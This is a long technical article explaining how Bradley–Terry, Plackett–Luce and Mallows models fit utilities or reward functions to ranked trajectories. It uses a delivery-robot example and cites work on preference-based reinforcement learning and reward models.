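# Plackett–Luce, Bradley–Terry and Mallows models for inferring utilities from ranked trajectories

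## Ranked trajectories and what is inferred from them

Bradley–Terry, Plackett–Luce and Mallows are statistical models that assign probabilities to the possible outcomes when a rater compares or ranks a set of items. A statistician can fit these models by finding the parameters that make the observed rankings most probable. The items have included racehorses, exam papers, chess players and sushi. In machine learning they are often recordings of behaviour, and the fitted model is used to measure how good the behaviour was.

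The need for such a measure comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) acts, receives a number called a reward after each step, and adjusts its behavior to collect more. For many tasks, nobody can specify the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that scrambles an egg, and proposed asking people to judge the agent's behavior instead. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach an agent a backflip. The researchers used comparisons rather than scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and comparisons were just as useful for learning.

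The practice has since spread. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) describes Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce as pervasive in the later stages of training large language models, where annotators rank responses to a prompt. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, ranks the behaviour of a simulated agent in place of a human rater.

### Four runs of a delivery robot

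A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions from a complete run, and a segment is a short piece of a trajectory. The clips that Christiano and colleagues showed were segments. The return of either is the sum of the rewards along it.

A trajectory's utility is the number a model assigns to it, with higher numbers for more preferred trajectories. Much of the work on learning from rankings equates utility with return, and *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that its "utility function" is what others in the field call the reward function. Whether raters respond to the return is a separate question. A trajectory's strength is the exponential of its utility. Strength is always positive, and some formulas are simpler when written in terms of it.

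Suppose a delivery robot carries a parcel along a busy corridor four times. The runs differ in how long they take and in whether the robot passes close to someone.

| Trajectory | Minutes | Close passes | Strength | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 8 | 2.08 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1.39 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.69 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

D's utility of zero is a convention. In Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce, only the differences between utilities affect the predictions, so adding 5 to all four utilities would not change any probability. Christiano and colleagues could likewise add any constant to their learned rewards without changing the predictions, so they normalized the rewards to an average of zero.

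A full ranking is a strict order of every trajectory shown, so four trajectories have 24 possible full rankings. A top-k ranking orders only the best k and leaves the rest unordered below them. For example, a top-2 ranking of trajectories A, B, C and D might put A first and B second without ordering C and D, so it is compatible with two of the 24 full rankings.

A statistical model of rankings assigns a probability to each of the 24 possible orders of four trajectories, and the probabilities add up to 1. Marden (2017) describes the two extremes in *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data*. The uniform model has no parameters and gives every order a probability of 1/24. The saturated model gives every order its own probability, which takes 23 free parameters, so it can match any data set exactly but doesn't simplify it. Plackett–Luce is between these extremes, with three free parameters,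 since one of the four strengths only sets the scale. Mallows needs a central order, called the reference ranking, and one number for how far raters stray from it. Ten trajectories have 3,628,800 possible orders, but Plackett–Luce still needs only nine free parameters.

Fitting any of these models requires the likelihood, which is the probability that the model gives to the observed rankings, as a function of its parameters. Suppose nine raters each compare B with C, and six put B first. If each rater independently puts B first with probability p, the likelihood is p⁶(1 − p)³, which is about 0.0020 at p = 1/2, 0.0033 at p = 2/3 and 0.0005 at p = 0.9. The maximum likelihood estimate is the value of p that makes the likelihood largest, which is 2/3. The odds that a rater puts B first are then two to one, the same as the ratio of B's strength to C's in the table.

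### Scoring these runs, or scoring any run

People fit ranking models to behaviour for one of two purposes, and the purpose affects how strong a conclusion the results can support.

Some users of these models want a separate utility for each trajectory in the set. Liu, Crispino and colleagues (2019), in *Model-based learning from preference data*, give an example from outside robotics. An online course has thousands of exam papers to mark, so each student ranks a handful of them, and a model merges the partial rankings into one order, which determines the grades. The robot's operator could do the same with A, B, C and D to find out which of four control programs behaved best, but the result would give no information about a fifth run.

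Others want a reward function, which scores any trajectory, ranked or not, from features of its behaviour. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) uses the simplest kind, a weighted sum of the features. For the delivery robot, weights of −0.69 per minute and −1.39 per close pass reproduce the four utilities in the table, once a constant is added to set D's utility to zero. The same function can score a run that no rater has seen. Run E, which lasts four minutes with no close pass, gets a utility of 0.69, the same as C.

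That score assumes that only minutes and close passes matter to the raters, and that the fourth minute lowers utility as much as the third. If the raters also mind a robot that blocks a doorway, E's score may be badly wrong, and rankings of A to D need not reveal the error. Those rankings can test one implication of the feature rule, which is that the utility gap between A and B equals the gap between C and D, because each pair differs by exactly one minute. Fitting a separate utility to each run removes this restriction and so fits the ranked runs at least as well, but it provides no score for runs that weren't ranked.

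Most of the robotics work aims to infer the reward function, because an agent in training keeps producing behaviour that nobody has ranked. Christiano and colleagues used a neural network instead of fixed weights to compute a reward for each step, then summed the rewards over the clip. T-REX, the method introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), learns a reward function from ranked demonstrations, none of which has to be good, and its agents significantly outperformed the demonstrator. *TROFI* (2025) applies T-REX to a set of old recordings. People rank a subset, the method learns a reward function from the ranking, and that function labels every state in the full set. *HALO* (2025) also learns a reward function, for robot navigation, but from ranked single actions instead of trajectories.

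### Why raters disagree

If a hundred people rank the four runs, they will not all give the same order. *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment* (Mao, Azari Soufiani and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two reasons for this.

In one case, which they call imperfect perception, the raters share an order but make mistakes in judging it. In their experiments, people ranked four sliding-tile puzzles by how many moves each was from its solution, or four pictures by how many dots each held. A picture with 200 dots and one with 208 have a correct order, though few people can see it at a glance.

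The other is population preference, where the raters want different things. Here the data were 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi, each from a different restaurant customer in Japan. Ranking sea urchin last reflects a customer's taste rather than an error of judgment.

A rater's mistake and a rater's priorities can produce the same ranking of the robot's runs. Run B is slow but keeps its distance, while C is fast but brushes past someone. A rater who places C above B may have missed the close pass on the video, or she may have seen it and care more about getting her parcel. Run A is faster than B and no less considerate, so placing B above A looks like a mistake, unless the rater has noticed something that the table leaves out. But in both pairs the stronger run has twice the strength of the other, so a model that uses only strengths gives the two reversals the same probability.

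The formula is the same whatever the reason for the disagreement, but its parameters mean different things. If raters misperceive a shared order, B's lead of 0.69 over C measures how easily people can tell that B is better, and two in three get it right. Adding raters then helps, because independent errors tend to cancel. If raters want different things, the same 0.69 means that one person in three would rather have C. Adding raters then only measures the division more precisely, and a robot built to follow the fitted utilities will serve the majority.

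Myers and colleagues describe a sharper case. A robot has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The fruit shelf is full, the shelf for cooked meals has some room, and the one with plenty of space holds toys. Different people reasonably choose different shelves, and a single reward function fitted to all their rankings is likely to fail at the task. (Their remedy is to fit several reward functions at once.)

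Rankings collected once from each person are weak evidence of whether raters disagree because of noise or different preferences. Asking the same person again helps, because a rater who flips between B and C on identical clips is showing noise, while two raters who consistently give opposite answers probably want different things. Repeated answers can still be ambiguous because behavior varies with circumstances. Myers and colleagues point out that a normally timid driver may drive more aggressively when in a hurry. The instructions also affect how to interpret disagreement. A rater asked only which run she likes better has no common standard to apply. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task, which supplies such a standard and makes mistakes the more natural explanation.

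Louis Thurstone made a similar distinction in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. In his Case I, a single observer judges the same pairs many times, and in his Case II, each member of a group judges every pair once. He thought the mathematics could safely be extended from the first case to the second, provided that the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular elements of the specimen. *Three Psychophysical Laws* explains that the law works with proportions of similar judgements, so it requires no correct answer and applies to qualities such as excellence, for which no outside measure exists. The models can be applied to trajectories only because they require no correct answer, but for the same reason, a good fit does not prove that the rankings reflect a shared true order.

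### From trajectory to estimate

Thurstone published his model in 1927, and the later models descend from it or converge with it. He supposed that each specimen produces an inner response that varies between occasions, and that the observer prefers whichever specimen produces the higher response at that moment. In 1928 Ernst Zermelo devised a model for rating chess players, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*. Colin Mallows extended the pairwise approach to whole rankings in 1957, then simplified it into the model now named after him. Duncan Luce derived the Bradley–Terry formula in 1959 from an axiom about how people choose from a set. Plackett (1975), in *The Analysis of Permutations*, defined probability distributions over complete orders and applied them to election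 data. Marden presents one of these, the Plackett–Luce model, as a model of a horse race. Thurstone's approach and Luce's agree if the inner responses follow a double exponential distribution instead of a normal one. This result is due to Eric Holman and Anthony Marley, and Yellott (1977) took it further in *The Relationship between Luce’s Choice Axiom, Thurstone’s Theory of Comparative Judgment*.

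Put to work on behaviour, the utility-based models follow one chain of steps:

1. Start with a trajectory, either as a bare label or as a list of features. Run A becomes "two minutes, no close pass".
2. Give it a utility, which is a free number under the first aim and a function of the features under the second.
3. Add a noise model, a rule for how the observed ranking comes to differ from the order of the utilities. In a random utility model the rater adds a random error to each utility and sorts by the result. If A's 2.08 happens to come out as 1.5 and B's 1.39 as 1.9, this rater places B above A.
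4. Work out the probability that the noise model implies for each possible ranking.
5. Multiply those probabilities over all the rankings collected, treating them as independent, and choose the utilities or weights that make the product largest. Myers and colleagues instead begin with a prior distribution over the weights and update it after each ranking, which also shows how uncertain the weights remain.

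The third step, the noise model, is also needed to infer the distances between utilities. Without it, a single ranking of A, B, C, D fits utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1 exactly as well as 1,000, 3, 2 and 1. The model infers distances from how often raters reverse a pair. If they almost never put B above A, the model infers a large gap between the two; if they do so nearly half the time, it infers a small one. The estimated size of the gap therefore depends on the chosen noise model, while the estimated order often does not. *ResponseRank* takes further evidence about distance from how long raters take to answer, treating a quick answer as a sign of a strong preference.

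The Mallows model leaves out the second step. Liu and colleagues explain that it works directly on orders, without a real-valued score, and that a ranking becomes less probable the further it is from the reference ranking. Fitted to the robot's four runs, the model would return an order, perhaps A, B, C, D, and a measure of how closely the raters kept to it, but it has no parameter for how much better A is than B.

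## Bradley–Terry: the probability that one trajectory beats another

The Bradley–Terry model applies to the simplest judgement a rater can make, a choice between two trajectories. Each trajectory i has a strength sᵢ, and the probability that a rater prefers i to j is i's share of their combined strength:

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

The delivery robot's runs A, B, C and D have strengths 8, 4, 2 and 1. A beats B with probability 8/(8+4), or 2/3. It beats C with probability 8/(8+2), or 4/5, and D with probability 8/(8+1), or 8/9. Only the ratio of the strengths matters, so B beats C and C beats D with probability 2/3 too, since each is twice as strong as the other run in its pair.

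Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by sᵢ, and then writing the strengths as exponentials of utilities, gives the form that is more common in machine learning:

P(i beats j) = σ(uᵢ − uⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. A utility gap of zero gives 1/2, and a large positive gap gives a probability close to 1. The utility gap equals the log-odds, the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P). A's odds of beating B are two to one, so A's lead over B in the table of utilities is log 2, or about 0.69. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this formula as the standard starting point for a reward model and a useful approximation of human preferences.

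### Fitting utilities to comparisons

The log-likelihood is the sum, over all comparisons, of

log σ(winner's utility − loser's utility)

Taking the logarithm turns the product of probabilities into a sum, and the same utilities maximize both. The derivative of this sum with respect to one trajectory's utility is the number of comparisons the trajectory won minus its expected number of wins under the current utilities.

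Six of the nine raters who compared B with C preferred B. If both utilities start at zero, the model predicts 4.5 wins for B, so the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to B's utility is 6 − 4.5 = 1.5, and raising that utility improves the fit. When B's utility exceeds C's by 0.69, the predicted number of wins is 6, the slope is zero and the likelihood is at its maximum. *Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2019) describes software whose default algorithm adjusts the strengths and stops when observed and predicted wins agree.

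Each comparison adds the probability of the opposite result to the slope for the winner, so surprising answers move the estimates most. The strengths in the table make A likely to beat D, so a win for A adds only 1/9 to A's slope, while a win for D would add 8/9 to D's.

Given which pairs the raters compared and how often, the fitted utilities depend only on each trajectory's total number of wins. Hamilton and colleagues illustrate this with cycles. Suppose one rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and another rater reverses all three preferences. Each trajectory wins once in either case, so the two sets of answers give identical utilities, and neither fit shows that the preferences were cyclic.

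### Replacing the utilities with a reward function

Christiano and colleagues kept the formula but replaced each segment's free utility with the return that their neural network predicted for it. They then minimized the cross-entropy loss, which equals the negative log-likelihood when every answer names a winner. They counted an answer of "equally good" as half a win for each segment and discarded pairs that the rater could not compare. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses the same formula and loss. Reward models for language models differ only in what they score. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that the utility in these models is a function of a prompt and a response.

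With a reward function, each comparison adjusts the function's weights instead of two separate utilities. If the function is a weighted sum of features, the adjustment is the difference between the winner's features and the loser's, multiplied by the predicted probability of the opposite result. A and C both take two minutes, but C includes one close pass and has a predicted probability of 1/5 of beating A. When a rater prefers A, the weight on close passes changes by 1/5 × (0 − 1), or −0.2, and the weight on minutes stays the same. This also lowers the utility of every other trajectory with a close pass, including those no rater has seen.

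How accurately comparisons determine the weights depends on how the compared trajectories differ. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that the error of the maximum likelihood weights shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. But their measure of error counts each direction in feature space according to how much the compared pairs differed along it. If raters compare only A with B and C with D, each pair differs only by one minute, so more answers would improve the estimate of the weight on minutes but give no information about the weight on close passes.

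Zhu and colleagues construct cases in which an agent that picks the action with the highest estimated reward earns, on average, at least 0.1 less than the best possible reward, however many comparisons there are. The estimate for a rarely compared action can be far too high by chance, and the agent then chooses that action. They show that a pessimistic agent, which lowers its reward estimates for poorly covered actions, avoids this problem if the data cover the good actions well enough.

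### The assumption about rater noise

Bradley–Terry has no separate parameter for rater noise. The logistic curve fixes how often raters reverse a pair at each utility gap:

| Utility gap | Probability that the better trajectory wins | Expected reversals in 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.667 | 333 |
| 1.39 | 0.800 | 200 |
| 2.08 | 0.889 | 111 |
| 4.60 | 0.990 | 10 |
| 6.91 | 0.999 | 1 |

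In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of an error depends only on the utility gap, so the pairs A–B and B–C, both with a gap of 0.69, must have the same error rate even if people find one choice much easier. The model also assumes that irrelevant details of the presentation have no effect. That assumption often fails in crowdsourced work, and *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier model, FactorBT, that adds a term for influences such as an item's position on the screen.

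The likelihood also treats the answers as independent given the strengths, so twenty answers from one person count the same as one answer each from twenty people. If that person cares unusually strongly about close passes, all twenty answers reflect that preference, and the estimates look more precise than they are.

The model also implies that the chance of an error approaches zero as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues thought their contractors might press the wrong key however obvious the answer, so they assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random. This lowers the probability that A beats D from 0.89 to 0.85 and caps every probability at 0.95. It also limits how much one mistake can distort the fit. If the gap is 10 and a rater picks the worse clip, the plain model gives that answer a probability of about 0.00005, and fitting the model will shrink the gap considerably to make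 the answer less improbable. With random answers included, the probability is at least 0.05.

The logistic curve is also a choice. It follows if raters add independent Gumbel errors (Yellott's double exponential) to each utility, while normal errors give Thurstone's model. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually produce very similar fits. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) instead estimates the curve from the data along with the utilities, requiring only that it never slopes downwards. In tests on football, baseball and tennis results, this could improve both the predictions and the rankings.

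### Log-odds add along a chain

If trajectory A has two-to-one odds of beating B, and B has two-to-one odds of beating C, then under Bradley–Terry A must have four-to-one odds of beating C. Odds multiply along a chain, so log-odds add (0.693 + 0.693 = 1.386). The model can therefore predict the odds for a pair that no rater has compared.

Hamilton and colleagues give Thomas Jech's (1983) argument that this rule is reasonable. Suppose a rater can't compare A with C directly, so they compare A with B and then B with C. A counts as the winner if A beats B and B beats C, and C counts as the winner if both results are reversed. Any other combination is inconclusive. If A beats B with probability 2/3 and B beats C with probability 2/3, the first outcome has probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and the second has probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so the odds in favor of A over C are again four to one.

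I. J. Good showed in 1955 that if log-odds add along every chain, the log-odds for any pair must equal the difference between the two items' scores, which is the Bradley–Terry model. An equivalent condition is that every cycle is equally likely in both directions. For the robot, the probability that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5 = 4/45, and the probability of the reverse cycle is 1/3 × 1/3 × 4/5 = 4/45.

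Bradley–Terry is less flexible than assigning each pair its own probability. Four trajectories form six pairs, and Bradley–Terry determines all six probabilities from only three free parameters. As Fang and colleagues point out, it cannot represent a pattern like rock–paper–scissors, in which each option usually beats the next and the last usually beats the first. Researchers can check for such a pattern only if raters also compare the last option with the first.

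### The zero point and the scale

Setting D's utility to zero is one convention. Another common one is to make the four utilities sum to zero, which gives 1.04, 0.35, −0.35 and −1.04.

Christiano and colleagues could add a constant to the reward for every step without changing the predicted preferences, but only because the two segments in each pair had the same number of steps. If one trajectory is longer, its total reward includes the constant more times, and the predicted preference changes.

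Comparisons between complete runs leave another ambiguity. Suppose the reward function gives the robot a bonus for entering the lift lobby and takes it back when the robot leaves. A run that starts and ends elsewhere has the same return with or without the bonus, so no comparison of complete runs can detect it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that, after unlimited comparisons of complete runs with a known level of logistic noise, the only remaining ambiguities are changes of this kind and changes to rewards that no run can reach. Comparing segments removes the ambiguity about the bonus, because a segment can end in the lobby before the bonus is taken back. In theory, it also fixes the zero point, because a single step can be compared with an empty segment, whose return is zero.

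The scale is harder to pin down. A more general version of the model gives the rater a reliability β:

P(i beats j) = σ(β(uᵢ − uⱼ))

A careful rater with β = 1 who faces a utility gap of 0.69 prefers the better run two times in three, and so does a careless rater with β = 0.5 who faces a gap of 1.39. The probability depends only on the product of β and the gap, so doubling every utility and halving β leaves the likelihood unchanged. Bradley–Terry sets β to 1, which makes rater noise the unit of utility. If the operator hires more careful raters, the fitted utilities of the same four runs will therefore be further apart.

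Any other way of fixing the scale is also a convention. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026), which uses the normal curve and has the same problem, fixes the spread of the utilities before any data arrive. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) rescales its reward function until the average preference probability across its evaluation trajectories is 0.9. Neither convention affects the order of the utilities, but the scale matters if an engineer adds the learned reward to another quantity, such as a penalty for energy use.

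When several raters judge the same pair, we can compare their reliabilities. If one prefers B to C 80% of the time and another 67%, their log-odds are 1.39 and 0.69, so the first is twice as reliable. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) estimates reliabilities this way, and its estimates are likewise correct only up to a common factor that depends on the true gap. Shejole and colleagues fix the spread of the rewards, then estimate rewards and reliabilities together. Their reliability scale runs from 1 for an ideal rater through 0 for one who clicks at random to −1 for one who deliberately gives wrong answers. In their experiments, the method performed well with both kinds of bad rater.

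For a single pool of raters and free utilities, a wrong value of β only rescales the estimated utilities. It does harm when something else fixes the scale, such as a prior distribution or a second type of feedback. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) studied robots that learn from both demonstrations and comparisons, and found that overestimating β was particularly damaging because the robot then gives unreliable input too much weight.

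Bradley–Terry infers the distance between two trajectories' utilities from how often raters reverse their preference, so raters who never reversed would not reveal that distance. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) shows that maximum likelihood efficiently estimates the weights of a linear utility function when the noise follows Bradley–Terry. It also shows that no method can guarantee accurate weights when there is no noise and the learner cannot choose which pairs to ask about.

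### Infinite and undetermined estimates

Suppose nine raters compare A with D and all of them prefer A. The likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows, so the maximum likelihood estimate of the gap is infinite. This can happen without an enormous true gap, since with the strengths in the table, all nine raters would prefer A about 35% of the time.

Estimates are finite if and only if, however one divides the trajectories into two groups, each group contains a trajectory that beat at least one from the other group. Fang and colleagues give this condition, which Lester Ford proved in 1957. A trajectory that always wins or always loses breaks the condition. In the 2002 NASCAR racing season, for example, four of the 87 drivers finished last in every race they entered, and an earlier analysis had to drop them.

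A disconnected set of comparisons causes a different failure. If raters compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the pairs, the data contain no information about whether A is better than C. Adding 10 to the utilities of both C and D leaves the likelihood unchanged. Turner and colleagues show that adding a single answer, in which A beats C, does not fix this. It connects the pairs in only one direction, so the estimated gap between them becomes infinite.

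Their software handles both failures by adding invented results. By default, each item receives half a win and half a loss against a hypothetical item of fixed strength. If A beats D in all nine of their comparisons, the estimated gap is then about 3.25, which corresponds to a 96% chance that A beats D. The invented results pull all the strengths towards equality, but only weakly when there are many real comparisons. When two groups are disconnected, however, the invented results alone determine the gap between them, so a finite estimate doesn't mean that the raters provided evidence about it.

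### Sensitivity near certainty

Even finite estimates can be fragile when raters almost always agree. Suppose B is a disastrous run in which the robot drops its parcel, while A and C go well. The strengths in the table do not apply here. Raters compare A with B and B with C, but not A with C.

If B beats C with probability 0.02, its odds are 1 to 49. If A beats B with probability 0.99, its odds are 99 to 1. Multiplying these odds gives A odds of about 2 to 1 against C, a probability of 0.67. If A instead beats B with probability 0.999, A's odds against C rise to about 20 to 1, a probability of 0.95. Whether A looks slightly better or far better than C therefore depends on nine in a thousand answers comparing A with B, which rarely beats either of them.

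Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, analyse this effect. At probabilities of 0.99 and 0.02, a small change in the first moves the implied A–C probability by about 22 times as much. With two probabilities of 2/3, as in the robot example, the factor is only 0.72. In their illustration, the proportion in the data is 0.99, and one model learns 0.9801 while another learns 0.9999. The implied probability for the third pair is then 0.50 in the first model and 0.995 in the second. (The paper prints the last value as 0.96 and 0.95, but its equation gives 0.995.) They also prove that any smooth, symmetric curve that rises from 0 to 1, including Thurstone's, has the same problem as the logistic curve.

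Xu and Kankanhalli fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds to see whether trained systems behave this way. The first animal beat the second in 99% of their comparisons, the second beat the third in a share that varied from 0 to 100%, and no example compared the first with the third. Small changes in the data sometimes moved the learned preferences from near 0 to near 1. But some jumps occurred where the theory did not predict them, which they suspect was due to existing biases in the language model or difficulties in training. The experiment supports the idea that strong preferences make trained models unstable, but it doesn't confirm the formula.

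They also report that Plackett–Luce is less affected when raters rank three or more options, and suggest collecting longer rankings despite the higher cost. But their theorem measures a different quantity for each model. For Bradley–Terry, it measures how the probability of one pairwise outcome changes with that of another, and for Plackett–Luce, how the probability of one full ranking changes with that of another. The pairwise marginals of Plackett–Luce follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so the jump from 0.67 to 0.95 would be the same under either model. Longer rankings can still help because a rater who ranks A, B and C together has to place A above or below C. The estimate for A against C then no longer depends entirely on how often each beat B.

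## Plackett–Luce: a ranking as repeated choice of the best remaining trajectory

Plackett–Luce extends the Bradley–Terry formula from two trajectories to any number. A rater who ranks A, B, C and D first picks the best of the four, then the best of the other three, then the better of the last two. At each stage, the probability of picking a trajectory is its strength divided by the total strength of all the trajectories that remain. The order ABCD requires three choices:

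| Stage | Remaining trajectories | Total strength | Pick | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 15 | A | 8/15 |
| 2 | B, C, D | 7 | B | 4/7 |
| 3 | C, D | 3 | C | 2/3 |

The probability of the whole order is 8/15 × 4/7 × 2/3 = 64/315, or about 0.203. This order is the most probable because it takes the strongest remaining trajectory at every stage. Even so, the model predicts that about four raters in five will give a different order. The reverse order, DCBA, has a probability of 1/315.

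For K trajectories in the order σ(1), σ(2), …, σ(K), the formula is

P(σ) = product over j = 1, …, K − 1 of s_σ(j) / (s_σ(j) + s_σ(j+1) + … + s_σ(K))

With two trajectories there is only one stage, and the formula becomes Bradley–Terry.

Marden describes an equivalent procedure that Silverberg proposed in 1980. A vase holds 15 balls, eight labelled A, four B, two C and one D. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, writes down its label if it is not already on the list, and puts the ball back. The order of the list follows the Plackett–Luce model.

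The formula needs two assumptions, which Han and Xu (2023) state separately in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*. One is Luce's choice axiom, which makes the probability of choosing a trajectory proportional to its strength. The other is that earlier choices affect later ones only by removing trajectories from the set. C's odds against D are two to one for first place, so they must still be two to one for second place after a rater has put A first. A rater who has just picked a fast run might start to look harder at speed, and the model can't represent that. Plackett's hierarchy of models allows such effects but needs more parameters.

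### Fitting utilities to full rankings

Written with utilities, the logarithm of the probability of one ranking is

sum over j = 1, …, K − 1 of [ u_σ(j) − log( exp(u_σ(j)) + … + exp(u_σ(K)) ) ]

The log-likelihood is the sum of this expression over all rankings. The sets can differ in size, so one rater can rank four trajectories and another ten.

Each term of the log-likelihood is a utility minus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. That logarithm is a convex function of the utilities, so the log-likelihood is concave and any local maximum is also global. If the utility is a weighted sum of features, the log-likelihood is also concave in the weights. It is generally not concave in the strengths themselves, or in the weights of a neural network. Khetan and Oh (2016) point out in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* that maximizing the likelihood is equally simple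 for pairs, single best choices and full rankings, but can be much harder for other kinds of incomplete ranking.

A concave log-likelihood does not guarantee finite estimates, and a single ranking never gives them. The condition for finite Bradley–Terry estimates applies here too, with "placed above" instead of "beat".

As in Bradley–Terry, the slope for each trajectory is its actual wins minus its predicted wins, except that a win now means being chosen from all the remaining trajectories. Suppose a rater gives the order ABCD and the current strengths are 8, 4, 2 and 1. C won once, but its predicted wins over the three stages were 2/15 + 2/7 + 2/3, or 1.09. The slope for C is therefore −0.09, and the slopes for A, B and D are 0.47, 0.16 and −0.54. This ranking slightly lowers C's utility even though C finished above D, because the rater passed over C twice.

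Unlike a Bradley–Terry fit, a Plackett–Luce fit depends on where in the rankings the wins occurred as well as on how many there were. Suppose one rater orders three trajectories ABC and another orders them CBA. They disagree about every pair, so Bradley–Terry, applied to all the pairs in the two rankings, gives A, B and C equal utilities. Plackett–Luce gives B a higher utility, with maximum likelihood strengths of 1 for A, √2 (about 1.41) for B and 1 for C. If all the strengths were equal, B would be expected to win 1/3 + 1/2 choices in each ranking, or 1.67 in total, but it won two, both at the second stage.

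Hunter's minorization–maximization algorithm from 2004 is a standard way to find these strengths. At each step, it replaces the log-likelihood with a simpler function that equals it at the current estimate and is never above it elsewhere. Maximizing the simpler function therefore cannot lower the likelihood. For Plackett–Luce, the step has a short formula:

new strength = number of choices won / sum of (1 / total strength) over all choices where the trajectory was available

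Starting from strengths of 1 in the two-rater example, B's new strength is 2 / (1/3 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/2) = 1.2. A was available in three choices and won one, so its new strength is 1 / (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/2) = 0.857, and C's is the same. After one step, B is 1.4 times as strong as each of the others, close to the final ratio of 1.41.

As alternatives, Turner and colleagues list general-purpose optimizers, which can maximize the likelihood directly, and a spectral algorithm, which comes close to the maximum in a single iteration. The quality of the software can matter as much as the method. In their 2019 tests on 5,000 sushi rankings, two packages that both used minorization–maximization took 0.14 and 23 seconds.

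As with Bradley–Terry, the same log-likelihood can train a reward network by gradient descent. *HALO*, which ranks single actions, does this for robot navigation. Annotators answered five yes-or-no questions about the robot's camera view, such as whether it could turn left. A formula used the answers to score each candidate action, and the scores determined the ranking. *HALO* uses Plackett–Luce partly to avoid a separate comparison for every pair of actions, since ten actions form 45 pairs but need only nine stages.

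In *HALO*, however, the scoring formula always produces the same order from the same answers. The rankings therefore do not directly sample human error, and the frequency of reversals cannot measure how strongly people prefer one action to another. The learned order may still be useful, but the distances between the rewards depend heavily on the formula, the network and the penalties added during training.

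### Adding noise once and sorting

The second derivation treats Plackett–Luce as a random utility model, in which the rater adds independent noise to each trajectory's utility once and ranks the trajectories by the results. All the noise comes from the Gumbel distribution with cumulative distribution function exp(−exp(−x)), so its variance is π²/6, about 1.64, whatever the trajectory's utility.

A change of variable shows why sorting gives the same formula. If z is a trajectory's noisy utility, let T = exp(−z). The highest z then has the lowest T, so we can treat T as a finishing time in an imaginary race. The probability that T exceeds t is exp(−st), where s is the trajectory's strength. This is an exponential distribution with an average of 1/s, so the average times of A, B, C and D are 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1. (These times have nothing to do with how long the robot took to deliver its parcel.)

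Two properties of exponential times complete the argument:

- The probability that a runner finishes first is its share of the total strength, which is 8/15 for A.
- The time a runner still needs does not depend on how long it has already been running. Once A finishes, the race between B, C and D is effectively starting again, and B comes next with probability 4/7.

The same reasoning gives C a probability of 2/3 against D, so the race produces ABCD with probability 64/315, as before.

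In the first derivation, the rater evaluates the remaining trajectories afresh at every stage, while in the second she evaluates each one only once. These procedures give the same ranking probabilities under Gumbel noise, which is unusual; under normal noise, they generally don't. Marden suspects that the agreement is "a bit of a fluke" rather than a sign of a deep connection. Because the probabilities are the same, a good fit can't show which procedure the raters used.

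Yellott proved in 1977 that the Gumbel shape is also necessary when there are at least three options. Suppose a rater adds independent errors from one distribution to the utilities and picks the highest result. Her choices obey Luce's axiom for all possible utilities only if the errors are Gumbel. With only two options, other error distributions produce exactly the same logistic curve. So even if Bradley–Terry fits pairwise answers perfectly, Plackett–Luce may not fit rankings of three or more.

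Yellott also showed that a weaker requirement leads to the same distribution. If someone can choose a cup of coffee, a cup of tea or a glass of milk, it seems reasonable that replacing each drink with k identical copies should not change the overall probability of choosing coffee. Among models with independent errors of a common shape, only the Gumbel model guarantees this for every k and every set of utilities. The largest of k Gumbel errors has the same distribution as a single one, shifted up by log k. This shift is the same for every drink, so the choice probabilities don't change.

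### Pairwise marginals are exactly Bradley–Terry

The probability that A finishes above B is 2/3, whether the rater ranks two trajectories or twenty. In the noise derivation, this is because the order of A and B depends only on their own noisy utilities. In the repeated-choice derivation, it is because A's odds against B are 8 to 4 at the stage when the rater first picks either of them, whichever other trajectories remain.

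We can check this by adding up the probabilities of complete rankings. When a rater ranks A, B and C, A finishes above B if A comes first, with probability 8/14, or if C comes first and A second, with probability 2/14 × 8/12. The total is 2/3.

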